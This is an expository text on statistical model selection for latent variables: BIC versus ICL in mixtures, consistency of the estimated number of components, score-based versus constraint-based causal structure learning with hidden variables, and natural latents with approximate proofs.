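BIC and ICL can disagree however large the sample is. Suppose half the items come from a normal distribution with mean −1.5 and half from one with mean 1.5, both with variance 1. The alternative model is a single normal distribution with variance 3.25. The two-class model uses 0.090 fewer bits per item, but its two extra parameters add a penalty of $\log_2 n$ bits, so BIC favors it once there are about 70 items. ICL also penalizes uncertainty about each item's class. This averages 0.240 bits per item, which is more than the two-class model saves, so ICL favors one class at any sample size. With 1,000 items, BIC favors two classes by 80 bits and ICL favors one by 160.

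The explicit code shows where ICL's choice changes. Stating the class takes 1 bit, and knowing it saves at least 1 bit only if the spread within a class is at most half the overall spread. This requires the means to be at least 3.46 within-class standard deviations apart. In our example they are 3 apart, so knowing the class saves less than the 1 bit needed to state it.

ICL's choice of one class seems too strict if the aim is to recover the source, since there really are two populations and assigning each item to the nearer mean would be right 93% of the time. But Baudry (2012) argues in *Estimation and Model Selection for Model-Based Clustering with the Conditional Classification Likelihood* that ICL is meant to find groups to which we can assign items with confidence. BIC estimates how many components we need to describe the distribution. If a cluster isn't Gaussian, BIC may use several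 Gaussian components to describe it, though many users would want to count these as one cluster. *Model Selection for Mixture Models* (2018) gives an example in which BIC chooses three components for data with two obvious clusters, because the third helps fit the irregular shape of one cluster.

The two criteria can disagree widely on real data. *Profiling phubbing practitioners using machine learning* applied both to a survey of people who ignore their companions to look at their phones. BIC selected five groups and ICL selected one. The researchers kept the five groups but warned against reading them as sharply separated types of people.

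A preference for confident assignments can also distort the classes. Baudry considers data from a single standard normal and fits two equally large classes with opposite means and a common variance. Maximizing the likelihood gives the correct answer, two identical classes with mean 0 and variance 1. If the fit also penalizes uncertainty about which class each point belongs to, the best solution has means of ±0.83 and a variance of 0.31. The classes are further apart than the data warrant because separating them makes the assignments more certain.

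### Can the data tell us how many classes there are?

BIC's answer to the question it was designed for depends on the model being right. Some errors come from the prior. The popular Dirichlet process mixture sets no limit on the number of classes, so analysts don't have to choose the number. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) applies it to data from a single standard normal, using normal classes with the correct variance. The paper proves that as the sample grows, the posterior probability that there is one class goes to 0, when it should go to 1. *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) extends this failure to find the true number to a wide range of other distributions. Under the prior, new classes keep appearing as the sample grows, so the posterior includes some small classes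 that don't exist.

An analyst can fix this by using a finite mixture with an ordinary prior on the number of classes. Agostino Nobile proved in 1994 that the posterior then settles on the true number as the data grow, provided the model assumes the right shape for each class's distribution. That shape is almost never exactly right. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) proved in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* that if it is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of every finite number of classes goes to 0.

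The proof has two steps. First, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on distributions closer and closer to the true one. Second, no mixture of, say, five Gaussians can get arbitrarily close to a distribution that isn't a finite mixture of Gaussians, so five classes are eventually ruled out, and so is any other fixed number. Switching from Bayes to MDL doesn't help, because a model with too few classes wastes some fixed number of bits per item, while the number of bits needed to add another class grows only with $\log n$.

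Cai and colleagues generated between 50 and 10,000 observations from two classes with means of −5 and 5, and fitted Gaussian mixtures. When the classes were Gaussian, the posterior concentrated on two components. When the classes had the more sharply peaked Laplace shape, the estimated number of components kept rising with the sample size. It also rose when 99% of the data came from two Gaussians and 1% from a Laplace distribution. For gene activity in mouse brain cells, the estimate matched the accepted number of cell types in a subset of 100 cells, then kept rising as they added more of the 3,008 cells. An upper limit on the number of components doesn't solve the problem, since the posterior typically concentrates at the limit.

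Dependence within classes has a similar effect. *Detecting Conditional Dependence Using Flexible Bayesian Latent Class Analysis* warns that if the model ignores this dependence, criteria such as BIC tend to select too many classes. Suppose half of all patients have insomnia, which directly causes fatigue, so that the two symptoms agree in 82% of patients. A third symptom is unrelated, and there are no subgroups. A one-class model that assumes independence has three parameters and uses 0.320 more bits per patient than necessary. A two-class model has seven parameters and fits perfectly. BIC therefore selects two classes once the sample reaches about 31 patients. ICL can select two classes as well, because in one of the best-fitting solutions the class is a copy of insomnia, which leaves no uncertainty about which class a patient belongs to.

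One reply is to use a richer model of each class. If we allow insomnia to affect fatigue directly, a one-class model fits perfectly with four parameters, and its BIC score is better than the two-class model's by $1.5\log_2 n$ bits. This works when we know what kind of dependence or shape to expect. But Cai and colleagues point out that the estimated number of classes will still diverge if the richer model is also slightly wrong. The class model can also be too flexible. Baudry observes that if a single class may be any mixture of Gaussians, one class is always enough, even for two clusters that are very far apart.

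The other reply is to stop requiring a perfect fit. *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (2015), by Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson, replaces the usual posterior with a "coarsened" one, which assumes only that the model generated data close to ours, rather than exactly the data we have. If we measure closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence, this is approximately the same as raising the likelihood to the power $\alpha/(\alpha+n)$, where $\alpha$ sets the tolerance. The data then never count for more than $\alpha$ items. With $\alpha = 500$, for example, an extra Gaussian class that saves 0.01 bits per item can save at most 5 bits in total, which is less than it takes to encode the class's three parameters. Under the ordinary posterior, the saving would grow with the data and eventually exceed that amount.

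*Coarsened mixtures of hierarchical skew normal kernels for flow cytometry analyses* (2020) combines both replies, allowing lopsided classes and coarsening the posterior. It uses them to count types of cell in blood and similar samples, where datasets are so large that small errors in the model matter a great deal. The user still has to choose the tolerance. A small cluster that the model doesn't predict could be a rare type of cell or a flaw in the assumed shape of a large class, and the user can't tell which from the fit alone.

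## Do scoring methods and independence tests learn the same structure from data?

Researchers often have samples but no graph, so they have to learn which variables depend directly on which. Constraint-based methods test for conditional independences and build a graph that implies the ones they find. Score-based methods search for the graph with the best BIC or marginal likelihood, which amounts to minimizing a code length.

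### Two routes to one graph

Suppose first that nothing is hidden. The clinic tests every patient for influenza, and an analyst has three variables: influenza, fever and cough. The best-known constraint-based method is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Scutari, Graafland and Gutiérrez (2018), in *Who Learns Better Bayesian Network Structures*, set out its modern version:

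1. Connect every pair of variables.
2. Test whether each connected pair is independent, first on its own, then given one neighbor, then given two, and so on. As soon as a test finds independence, remove the edge and record which variables separated the pair.
3. If two unconnected variables share a neighbor that was not among the variables that separated them, point both arrows at that neighbor. This pattern is a v-structure.
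4. Direct any other edge for which one direction would create a cycle or a new v-structure.

At the clinic, fever and cough are dependent, but they are independent given influenza. PC therefore removes the edge between them and returns fever — influenza — cough, without arrows. The data can't determine the arrows, because a common cause and a chain imply the same independence. Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. Graphs in the same class connect the same pairs of variables and have the same v-structures.

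Greedy equivalence search (GES) starts with no edges. It repeatedly adds the edge that improves the score most until no addition helps, then removes edges for as long as removals help. Connecting influenza to either symptom saves 0.278 bits per patient, while connecting fever to cough saves only 0.096, so GES adds the two influenza edges first. With those edges in place, a third edge between fever and cough would add parameters without saving any more bits, so GES stops at the same class as PC.

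The two methods agree because they calculate the same quantity. If we add an arrow from $X_j$ to $X_i$, the code for the data becomes shorter by

$$n\,\hat I(X_i;X_j \mid \mathrm{Pa}_i) - \frac{k}{2}\log_2 n \text{ bits.}$$

Here $\mathrm{Pa}_i$ stands for the parents $X_i$ already has, $\hat I$ is the mutual information estimated from the sample given those parents, and $k$ is the number of parameters the arrow adds. An independence test compares the same $\hat I$ with a threshold. In *High-dimensional consistency in score-based and hybrid structure learning*, Nandy, Hauser and Maathuis (2015) derived the formula for normally distributed variables and concluded that PC and GES rest on the same principle. In *Conditions Under Which Conditional Independence and Scoring Methods Lead to Identical Selection*, Cowell (2013) gave a stronger result for discrete variables. If the data are complete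 and we know the order in which variables can influence one another, every search by tests has an equivalent search by scores. He calls the division between the two approaches "largely a myth" in that setting.

### Local consistency

As the sample grows, the first term in the formula eventually exceeds the second if $X_i$ and $X_j$ are dependent given the parents, because each case adds a fixed saving on average. If they are independent given the parents, chance alone makes the first term about $0.72k$ bits on average, whatever the sample size, and the second term eventually exceeds that.

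A score is **locally consistent** if, in the limit of large samples, adding an arrow from $X_j$ to $X_i$ raises the score when the two are dependent given $\mathrm{Pa}_i$ and lowers it when they are independent given $\mathrm{Pa}_i$. Chickering and Meek give this definition in *Finding Optimal Bayesian Networks* (2013) and credit Chickering (2002) with proving that the Bayesian score is locally consistent.

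Chickering (2002), in *Optimal Structure Identification With Greedy Search*, showed that greedy search doesn't get stuck, even though local consistency concerns only one edge at a time. He proved Christopher Meek's conjecture that if graph $H$ can represent every distribution that graph $G$ can, then we can turn $G$ into $H$ by adding and reversing single edges, with $H$ still able to represent every distribution the current graph can after each step. In reverse, this means that if GES has reached a graph with needless edges, it can always improve the score by deleting one edge from some graph in the same equivalence class.

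PC and GES therefore reach the same equivalence class with unlimited data, under the following assumptions. The samples are independent and come from one distribution. No common cause of the variables is missing from the data, and nobody selected the cases in a way that depends on the variables. The true distribution belongs to the family that the score uses, and the tests' error rates fall to zero as the sample grows. The distribution is also **faithful** to the true graph, meaning that every independence in it follows from the graph rather than from a coincidence in the parameters.

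Without faithfulness, both methods can return the same wrong graph. Suppose coffee makes people more alert directly but less alert by reducing their sleep, and the two effects cancel exactly. Coffee and alertness are then independent, though each is statistically dependent on sleep. PC removes the edge between coffee and alertness and makes sleep an effect of both. If the variables are normally distributed, that graph fits perfectly with one edge fewer than the true graph, so it also gets a better BIC score.

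A greedy search can also miss the graphs that score best. Let $A$ and $B$ be fair coin flips and let $C = A \text{ xor } B$. Every pair is independent, so PC deletes every edge, and GES never adds one because no single edge shortens the description. But a graph in which $A$ and $B$ both point at $C$ shortens it by one bit per case. A search over all graphs would find this graph, tied with the two in which the arrows point at $A$ or at $B$ instead. Chickering and Meek exclude such cases by assuming that a variable that depends on a set of variables also depends on at least one member of the set taken alone.

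### How strong must a dependence be?

With finite data, scoring methods and independence tests use different thresholds. For an edge that adds one parameter, BIC requires $n\hat I$ to exceed $\tfrac12 \log_2 n$ bits. The usual likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level requires $n\hat I$ to exceed 2.77 bits, whatever the sample size.

| Samples | 5% test, bits per sample | BIC, bits per sample | False edges per 1,000 independent pairs, test | False edges per 1,000 independent pairs, BIC |
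|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0277 | 0.0332 | 50 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 0.0028 | 0.0050 | 50 | 8.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.00028 | 0.00066 | 50 | 2.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000028 | 0.0000100 | 50 | 0.2 |

If two roughly fair bits agree in 535 of 1,000 observations, the test finds a dependence but BIC leaves the edge out. The methods disagree in this way whenever the number of agreements is between about 531 and 542. In some of these cases the dependence is real and BIC wrongly omits the edge, while in others the bits agree this often by chance and the test gives a false positive.

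Both thresholds shrink as the sample grows, so any real dependence will eventually exceed both. Two binary variables that agree 53.7% of the time share 0.004 bits of information, which typically exceeds the test's threshold after about 700 samples and BIC's after about 1,300. The ratio of BIC's threshold to the test's grows with $\log n$, from 1.8 at 1,000 samples to 3.6 at a million. Below about 47 samples, BIC is the more permissive of the two. If two variables are independent, a 5% test finds a false dependence one time in twenty at any sample size, so PC recovers the true class only if the analyst lowers the significance level as the sample grows.

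The gap is wider for edges with more parameters. An edge between two tokens in the topic example adds nine parameters, because each token has four possible values. With 1,000 samples, the test requires 0.012 bits per sample to include the edge, and BIC requires 0.045.

These differences are not disagreements about what counts as structure. With 1,000 samples, an analyst who tests at the 0.86% level applies the same threshold as BIC to edges that add one parameter.

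### Equal thresholds, different graphs

Scutari and colleagues used this fact to separate the effects of the threshold and the search. They gave both families the same criterion and tried to recover ten discrete networks, with 20 to 442 variables, and four networks of normally distributed variables. Sample sizes ranged from a tenth of the number of parameters to five times that number. They counted the edges that differed from the true graph.

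With BIC's threshold, the best score-based method was tabu search, a greedy search that avoids returning to recently visited graphs. On discrete networks, it was the most accurate of all the methods in 4 of the 10 networks with small samples and in all 10 with large samples. On the normally distributed networks, it did worse than the constraint-based methods at every sample size. In small samples, it produced two to ten times as many edges as the true graph, while the constraint-based methods produced 0.1 to 0.8 times as many. With a full Bayesian score instead of BIC, tabu search became the most accurate in seven of the eight combinations of network and sample size.

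The opposite errors probably arise because PC deletes an edge if any one of many tests fails to detect a dependence, while a greedy search adds an edge if a single comparison favors it. Ramsey, Andrews and Spirtes (2025), in *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery*, call this weakness of PC the repeated testing problem. If each test independently had a 95% chance of detecting a real dependence, an edge that had to pass 20 tests would survive only 36% of the time. PC never restores a deleted edge, and the deletion affects which tests it runs next.

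Greedy search has its own difficulty with many variables, because chance correlations can lead it to add false edges. With 1,000 independent variables and a sample size of 1,000, adding an edge would improve the BIC score for about 4,300 of the 499,500 pairs. Nandy and colleagues needed a stronger penalty than BIC's to prove that GES finds the right class when the number of variables grows with the sample size. They also had to assume that no real dependence is too close to zero, as in earlier proofs for PC.

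In practice, neither family has a clear lead at this scale. *Scalable Structure Learning of Bayesian Networks by Learning Algorithm Ensembles* describes a preliminary trial of 15 methods on networks of 1,000 variables. The 2025 paper reports that only two reached an F1 score of about 0.5 in a reasonable time, a fast version of GES and a version of PC. (F1 combines the share of proposed edges that are correct with the share of true edges found, and 1 is perfect.)

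### When the cause is missing

Now suppose the clinic didn't test for influenza. Fever and cough are still dependent, and with only those two variables nobody can tell whether one causes the other or something else causes both. Suppose the clinic also recorded sunstroke, which causes fever, and smoking, which causes cough. If fever caused cough, sunstroke would be associated with cough, and if cough caused fever, smoking would be associated with fever. If neither association exists, fever and cough must have a hidden common cause.

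The Fast Causal Inference algorithm (FCI) extends PC to make inferences of this kind. It draws a double-headed arrow between two variables with a hidden common cause and puts circles at the ends of edges whose direction it can't determine. It also tests many more conditioning sets than PC does, which makes the repeated testing problem worse.

If a score-based method considers only graphs over the observables, no graph has exactly the right independences for these four variables, so the method has to include an extra edge, such as one from sunstroke to cough. Chickering and Meek simulated this structure with a three-valued variable in place of fever and two values for everything else. Two graphs over the observables, one with 18 parameters and the other with 20, were adequate and had no edge that could be removed. When GES found one of the two, it chose the smaller about three quarters of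 the time, and larger samples didn't improve this.

But a graph that includes the hidden cause, influenza, as a two-valued latent needs only 15 parameters and fits perfectly. BIC and FCI disagreed because the search left out this latent. If we allow latents, BIC favors positing influenza, just as FCI does.

Ramsey and colleagues combine the approaches in their FCIT algorithm, which starts from a graph chosen by score and then runs only the independence tests that could change it. They compared it with LV-Dumb, which converts the graph chosen by score into FCI's notation without running any tests. LV-Dumb can never draw a double-headed arrow, the mark of a hidden common cause, yet it often matched FCIT's accuracy in simulations. A method can therefore have high overall accuracy without ever finding a hidden common cause.

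### Four scores and a latent

If four test scores all depend on one hidden ability, no two scores are independent, whichever other scores we condition on. So FCI will connect every pair. Its tests can't distinguish one hidden ability from two, because that information is in the sizes of the correlations.

Suppose the scores are normally distributed and have correlations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 with the ability. The correlation between any two scores is then the product of their correlations with the ability, so $\rho_{12} = 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. Four scores can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and each time the product of the two pairs' correlations is $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 \approx 0.302$. The equalities between these three products are called **tetrad constraints**.

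Now suppose the first two scores measure verbal ability, the other two measure spatial ability, and the two abilities correlate at 0.5. The correlation between any verbal score and any spatial score is then half what it was.

| Product of correlations | One ability | Two abilities |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho_{12}\,\rho_{34}$ | 0.302 | 0.302 |
| $\rho_{13}\,\rho_{24}$ | 0.302 | 0.076 |
| $\rho_{14}\,\rho_{23}$ | 0.302 | 0.076 |

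Only one equality survives, and it shows which scores belong together.

**Rank constraints** generalize this. The correlations between two groups of variables form a table, with one group as rows and the other as columns. In linear models, if $k$ latents separate the groups, the table has rank at most $k$. With scores 1 and 2 as rows and 3 and 4 as columns, the table has rank 1 whether there is one ability or two. With scores 1 and 3 as rows and 2 and 4 as columns, it has rank 1 if there is one ability and rank 2 if there are two.

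A similar rule applies to the joint probability table of two discrete variables. In the topic example, the table for two tokens has identical rows for "cat" and "dog", and identical rows for "hammer" and "saw". The table has rank 2, so any latent that mediates between the tokens must have at least two values.

A score uses the same facts as the independence tests. A model with two abilities has one more parameter than a model with one, the correlation between the abilities. If the tetrad constraints fail, the one-ability model needs a fixed number of extra bits per person, so BIC favors two abilities once the sample is large enough. BIC sums out the latent variables, so it can agree with tests that never estimate anyone's ability.

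### Finding a tree from distances

If the graph is a tree with the observables at its tips, we can turn correlations into distances. For normally distributed variables, the **information distance** between variables $i$ and $j$ is $d_{ij} = -\log_2|\rho_{ij}|$. Correlations multiply along a path, so distances add. In the two-ability example, the first score is 0.152 from verbal ability, verbal ability is 1 from spatial ability, and spatial ability is 0.515 from the third score, so the first and third scores are $0.152 + 1 + 0.515 = 1.667$ apart.

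We can then find the latents from distances between the observables alone. The first score is 0.170 closer to the third than the second score is, and also 0.170 closer to the fourth. The differences are equal because the paths from the first two scores leave through the same latent, so those scores share a parent. The first score is 1.363 closer to the second than the third score is, but 0.637 further from the fourth, so the first and third scores don't share a parent. The two equal differences of 0.170 express the surviving tetrad equality in logarithms.

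*Learning Latent Tree Graphical Models* (2010) builds whole trees this way, by grouping siblings under a new latent, treating that latent as a leaf, and repeating. Errors can build up because each round depends on the last. The paper's second algorithm therefore starts with a tree over the observables that joins close neighbors, and searches for latents only within small neighborhoods. *Guaranteed Scalable Learning of Latent Tree Models* (2014) runs these local searches in parallel.

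To learn a tree by BIC alone, an analyst has to propose trees, fit each one's parameters and compare their scores. This is slower, but BIC also provides a standard for whether a latent is worth including. *Unsupervised learning of transcriptional regulatory networks via latent tree graphical models* (2016) uses both methods to study how genes regulate one another. Its algorithm uses distances to choose where to try adding latents, then rejects those that don't improve BIC.

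Neither method can detect some latents. For example, we could insert a third latent between verbal and spatial ability, at distance 0.4 from one and 0.6 from the other, without changing any distance between the scores. Every graph therefore has infinitely many equivalents with extra latents, so both methods have to assume that such latents are absent.

### Latents that cause one another

Recent methods allow more general graphs among the latents. In *Score-based Greedy Search for Structure Identification of Partially Observed Causal Models*, Dong, Ng and colleagues (2025) prove a counterpart of Chickering's result for linear models with hidden variables. They assume that the observables don't affect one another and that the latents fall into groups. Each group of $k$ latents must have at least $2k$ observables that depend on that group and no other. They also assume a broader form of faithfulness,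 which excludes coincidental rank constraints as well as coincidental independences. Under these assumptions, any graph that has the fewest free parameters among those that fit the data perfectly has the same edges and v-structures as the true graph, including those that involve latents.

Counting those free parameters is hard when there are latents, so their algorithm, LGES, avoids it. LGES starts with half as many latents as observables, adds every edge the assumptions allow, and then deletes edges. A deletion can't increase the number of free parameters. LGES keeps a deletion if the log-likelihood per sample changes by no more than $0.25\,(\ln n)/n$, which is half of BIC's per-sample penalty for one parameter. Each deletion imposes rank constraints, often several, and the change in likelihood tests them together.

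The experiment compared LGES with three constraint-based methods on 20 random graphs, which had 20 variables on average, 5 of them hidden. The figures are F1 scores for identifying which variables are connected.

| Method | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| LGES (score) | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| FOFC (tetrad tests) | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| RLCD (rank tests) | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| GIN (independence tests) | 0.27 | 0.47 |

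The comparison with RLCD is the most informative because RLCD is designed to recover much the same structure as LGES. FOFC assumes that each observable has a single latent parent, which needn't be true of these graphs, and GIN isn't designed to recover the edges between latents. RLCD does far worse than LGES with 100 samples but nearly matches it with 1,000, as we would expect if the two methods have the same target and the tests are less reliable in small samples. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to weak tests and to early mistakes that affect later steps.

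They also applied LGES to 25 questions from a personality survey with 19,719 respondents. LGES was not given the trait each question was meant to measure, but it linked every question to a latent matching that trait. It also linked some questions to other traits, such as "I feel comfortable around people", which depended on agreeableness and neuroticism as well as extraversion. Its graph fitted better than the standard five-factor model, with an error of 0.054 compared with 0.072 on an index that adjusts for the number of parameters. This comparison favors LGES because its graph was chosen to fit these answers, while psychologists had specified the five-factor model in advance.

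## When must two models share a latent variable?

Ann and Ben make the same predictions about the tokens but posit different latents. Wentworth and Lorell see this as an example of a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous, which is that theories can make the same testable predictions and have entirely different internal structures.

With two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, when can Ann be sure that her latent is a function of Ben's, whichever mediator he uses?

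The answer depends on **redundancy**. A latent is redundant if each observable alone determines it, so that $H(\Lambda \mid X_i) = 0$ for every $i$. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the color of a bike, which we can usually tell from any small patch of a photograph of the bike. A latent is natural if it both mediates and is redundant.

### Every mediator determines every redundant variable

Let $\Lambda$ be any mediator and $R$ any redundant variable.

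1. Because $R$ is redundant, there are functions with $R = f_1(X_1)$ and $R = f_2(X_2)$.
2. Once we fix a value of $\Lambda$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too.
3. But both of these are $R$, so $R$ is independent of itself. That is possible only if $R$ has a single value, since otherwise learning $R$ would change the probabilities of $R$.
4. Each value of $\Lambda$ therefore allows only one value of $R$, which makes $R$ a function of $\Lambda$.

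Let $N$ be a natural latent. Since $N$ is redundant, every mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator. Since $N$ also mediates, it determines every redundant variable, so it is the largest redundant variable. Any two natural latents therefore determine each other and differ only in the names of their values.

So Ann has her guarantee if her latent is natural. With two observables, there is no other way to get it. Ben could use a copy of $X_1$ or a copy of $X_2$ as his latent, since both mediate. If Ann's latent is a function of whatever Ben chooses, it must be a function of $X_1$ and also of $X_2$, which is redundancy. (This assumes that Ann's latent mediates. Otherwise she could use a constant, which is a function of everything and explains nothing.)

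With three or more observables, Ann can sometimes have the guarantee even if her latent is not redundant. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be fair coin flips, and let $X_3$ record whether they differ. Every pair is independent, so the only redundant variable is a constant. But the three together are dependent, and a mediator can make them independent only by determining all three values. Ann can therefore use those values as her latent and be sure that Ben's latent determines them.

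### One variable from two criteria

In the topic example, Ann's topic is a natural latent, but Ben's first token isn't, because someone who sees only the second token still has 1 bit of uncertainty about the first.

This settles part of the comparison between description length and conditional independence. If a natural latent $N$ exists, any other mediator $\Lambda$ has $H(\Lambda) \ge H(N)$, with equality only if $\Lambda$ is a relabeling of $N$. Minimizing entropy among the mediators therefore selects $N$. $N$ also has zero code excess, because the observables are independent given $N$ and determine its value. Every latent with zero code excess is a mediator, so minimizing entropy among those latents also selects $N$.

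Without the limit on size, neither criterion can do this, since both also accept the first token and a copy of all three.

### The approximate version

Real latents rarely meet these conditions exactly, so it matters that the theorem also holds approximately:

$$H(R \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(R \mid X_1) + H(R \mid X_2).$$

The proof splits the uncertainty about $R$ that remains given $\Lambda$ into two parts. Learning $X_1$ would remove the first part, $I(R;X_1 \mid \Lambda)$, and leave the second, which is at most $H(R \mid X_1)$. The first part is at most the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share given $\Lambda$, plus the uncertainty about $R$ that remains given $X_2$. Adding the two bounds gives the formula.

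*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) derives approximate versions of all three results for natural latents, that a natural latent is the smallest mediator, the largest redundant variable, and unique. For example, if two latents each have errors of at most 0.01 bits on every condition, each has at most 0.03 bits of uncertainty given the other. An approximate natural latent's code excess is at most its mediation error plus the smaller of its redundancy errors.

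Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a biased coin. Carol thinks every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches are independent given the bias. The first batch determines its own median exactly, and the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, nearly all from cases where the bias is close to 1/2. By the formula, knowing the bias can leave at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median. Wentworth and Lorell's simpler bound is 0.12 bits because it counts the larger redundancy error twice. The actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits.

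The median is redundant but far from mediating. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and conditioning on the median leaves 2.9 of them. The bias, by contrast, mediates but is not fully redundant. Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias of a die to be an approximate natural latent over two batches of 500 rolls, because both batches give similar estimates. For a coin, though, a second batch of equal size adds about half a bit to what the first reveals about the bias, however large the batches are. This error shrinks as a share of the information the batches have in common, because that information keeps growing with batch size.

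### Noisy copies have no natural latent

The two noisy copies have no Gács-Körner common information, so the only redundant variable is a constant, and a constant doesn't mediate between them. No latent satisfies both conditions exactly, and none of the earlier candidates comes close.

| Latent | Dependence left, in bits | Uncertainty given $X_1$ | Uncertainty given $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.320 | 0 | 0 |
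| Generator $Z$ | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Lopsided latent | 0 | 0.380 | 0.380 |
| Copy of $X_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0.680 |

If Ann uses $Z$, the theorem guarantees only that Ben's mediator leaves at most 0.938 bits of uncertainty about $Z$. This bound is almost uninformative because $Z$ has only 1 bit of entropy.

Ben's bit can differ from Ann's even if he also posits a fair bit with two copies that are each wrong 10% of the time. When the copies disagree, both values of $Z$ are equally likely, so Ann and Ben may assign it different values. If each independently draws a value from the correct probabilities given the copies, Ben's value leaves 0.499 bits of uncertainty about Ann's. Factor analysis has a similar difficulty. Peeters (2026) points out in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* that the factors can't be definitively recovered even when we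 know how many there are and have ruled out rotations.

The guarantee becomes useful as the copies improve, well before they are perfect. If each copy is wrong one time in a thousand, either one alone leaves 0.011 bits of uncertainty about $Z$, so every mediator leaves at most 0.023 bits. The smallest mediator and $Z$ are then nearly the same variable.

### When does a natural latent exist?

If $N$ is an exact natural latent over two observables, then $f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ with probability 1. Wentworth and Lorell call this a deterministic constraint, because seeing one observable rules out some values of the other. Mediation requires the observables to be independent given the value of the constraint. Conversely, if the observables satisfy a deterministic constraint and are independent given its value, that value is a natural latent.

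In the topic example, the constraint is that both tokens come from the same topic. In the odd-and-even example, both numbers must have the same parity, and that parity is the natural latent. More generally, if we can reorder the rows and columns of the joint probability table so that the nonzero entries form separate rectangular blocks, and the observables are independent within each block, then the block label is an exact natural latent.

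A constraint alone doesn't guarantee an exact natural latent. Suppose the second token repeats the first 75% of the time and is otherwise the other word from the same topic. The tokens still share a topic, and every mediator still determines that topic. But the tokens still have 0.189 bits of dependence given the topic, so there is no exact natural latent.

Irrelevant observables cause a different failure. If we add a coin flip to the three tokens as a fourth observable, the topic still mediates, but the coin doesn't reveal it. The topic is therefore no longer a natural latent over all four observables, though it still is over the three tokens. With many observables, requiring each one to reveal the latent excludes most concepts we would want. Condensation, which comes next, lets each latent concern only some of the observables.

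Wentworth and Lorell say that the interesting natural latents are usually approximate. One example is a gas at equilibrium in a container. Any chunk with enough molecules gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and the detailed states of well-separated chunks are roughly independent given the temperature. Another is a random process in which one part of the state almost never changes over some period, while the rest gets thoroughly scrambled. The early and late states both reveal the part that lasts and share little else.

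### Latents with noise in them

There is a looser kind of redundancy that allows a latent to contain random noise. It requires only that once we know one observable, the other reveals nothing more about the latent:

$$I(\Lambda;X_2 \mid X_1) = I(\Lambda;X_1 \mid X_2) = 0.$$

Wentworth and Lorell call a mediator that meets this condition a "stochastic" natural latent, and one that meets the stricter condition "deterministic". The topic together with an unrelated coin flip is stochastic but not deterministic, because no token reveals how the coin landed. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) suggested a more realistic case, in which the temperature affects both whether a mirror is foggy and whether someone has goosebumps. If both happen at about the same temperatures, then once we have seen the mirror, the skin adds almost no information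 about the temperature. From either one we can infer whether the temperature is in the range where mirrors fog, though not its exact value. Whether it is in that range is a deterministic latent.

The stochastic version is easier to look for in data because an analyst can search for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. But its guarantee is weaker. In an earlier draft of Wentworth and Lorell's paper, which used this version, the guarantee was only that Ann's latent could be "faithfully expressed" in terms of Ben's.

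In the exact case we can always discard the noise and keep the block label. In April 2025, *$500 Bounty Problem* offered a prize for a proof of the approximate version, that if a stochastic natural latent exists with small errors, then so does a deterministic one with comparable errors. Four months later Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof. They first replaced the latent with a "resampled" one, drawn at random from the original latent's probabilities given $X_2$ alone. They then looked for a latent whose error on one condition couldn't be reduced without increasing its error on another, and merged any values of that latent that gave the same predictions.

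The first step relied on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which argued that resampling increases the redundancy errors by at most a constant factor. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026) report that they spent about 20 hours working through the proof, hoping to improve its bound, and found a fatal flaw.

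This example shows how resampling can go wrong. Let the latent be whether there is a fire, let $X_1$ be a camera that shows whether there is one, and let $X_2$ be an alarm. Fires happen on one day in a million and always set off the alarm, which also goes off by mistake on one day in a million. The camera leaves no uncertainty about the latent, and the alarm leaves one bit on the two days in a million when it rings, so the errors are 0 and 0.000002 bits.

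Resampling from the alarm produces a new latent that is "fire" or "no fire" with equal probability when the alarm rings, and "no fire" otherwise. The camera predicts this new latent poorly. When the camera shows no fire, hearing the alarm raises the probability that the new latent is "fire" from almost zero to one half. The error is 0.00001 bits, about five times the original. If fires and false alarms each happen one day in a trillion, the ratio is ten, and it grows without limit as they become rarer. This happens because Kullback-Leibler divergence gives little weight to a combination that is rare in the original distribution, and resampling can make that combination much more common. Resampling does work if the error is measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence instead, because the new errors are then at most five times the sum of the old ones.

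The example refutes the step but not the conjecture, since the original latent is already approximately deterministic. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* reports a partial result toward a repair. Any function of $X_1$ and $X_2$ together has redundancy errors of at most $H(X_2 \mid X_1)$ and $H(X_1 \mid X_2)$. This bound is useful when the observables nearly determine each other, as accurate copies do, but not when each contains a lot of detail that the other lacks.

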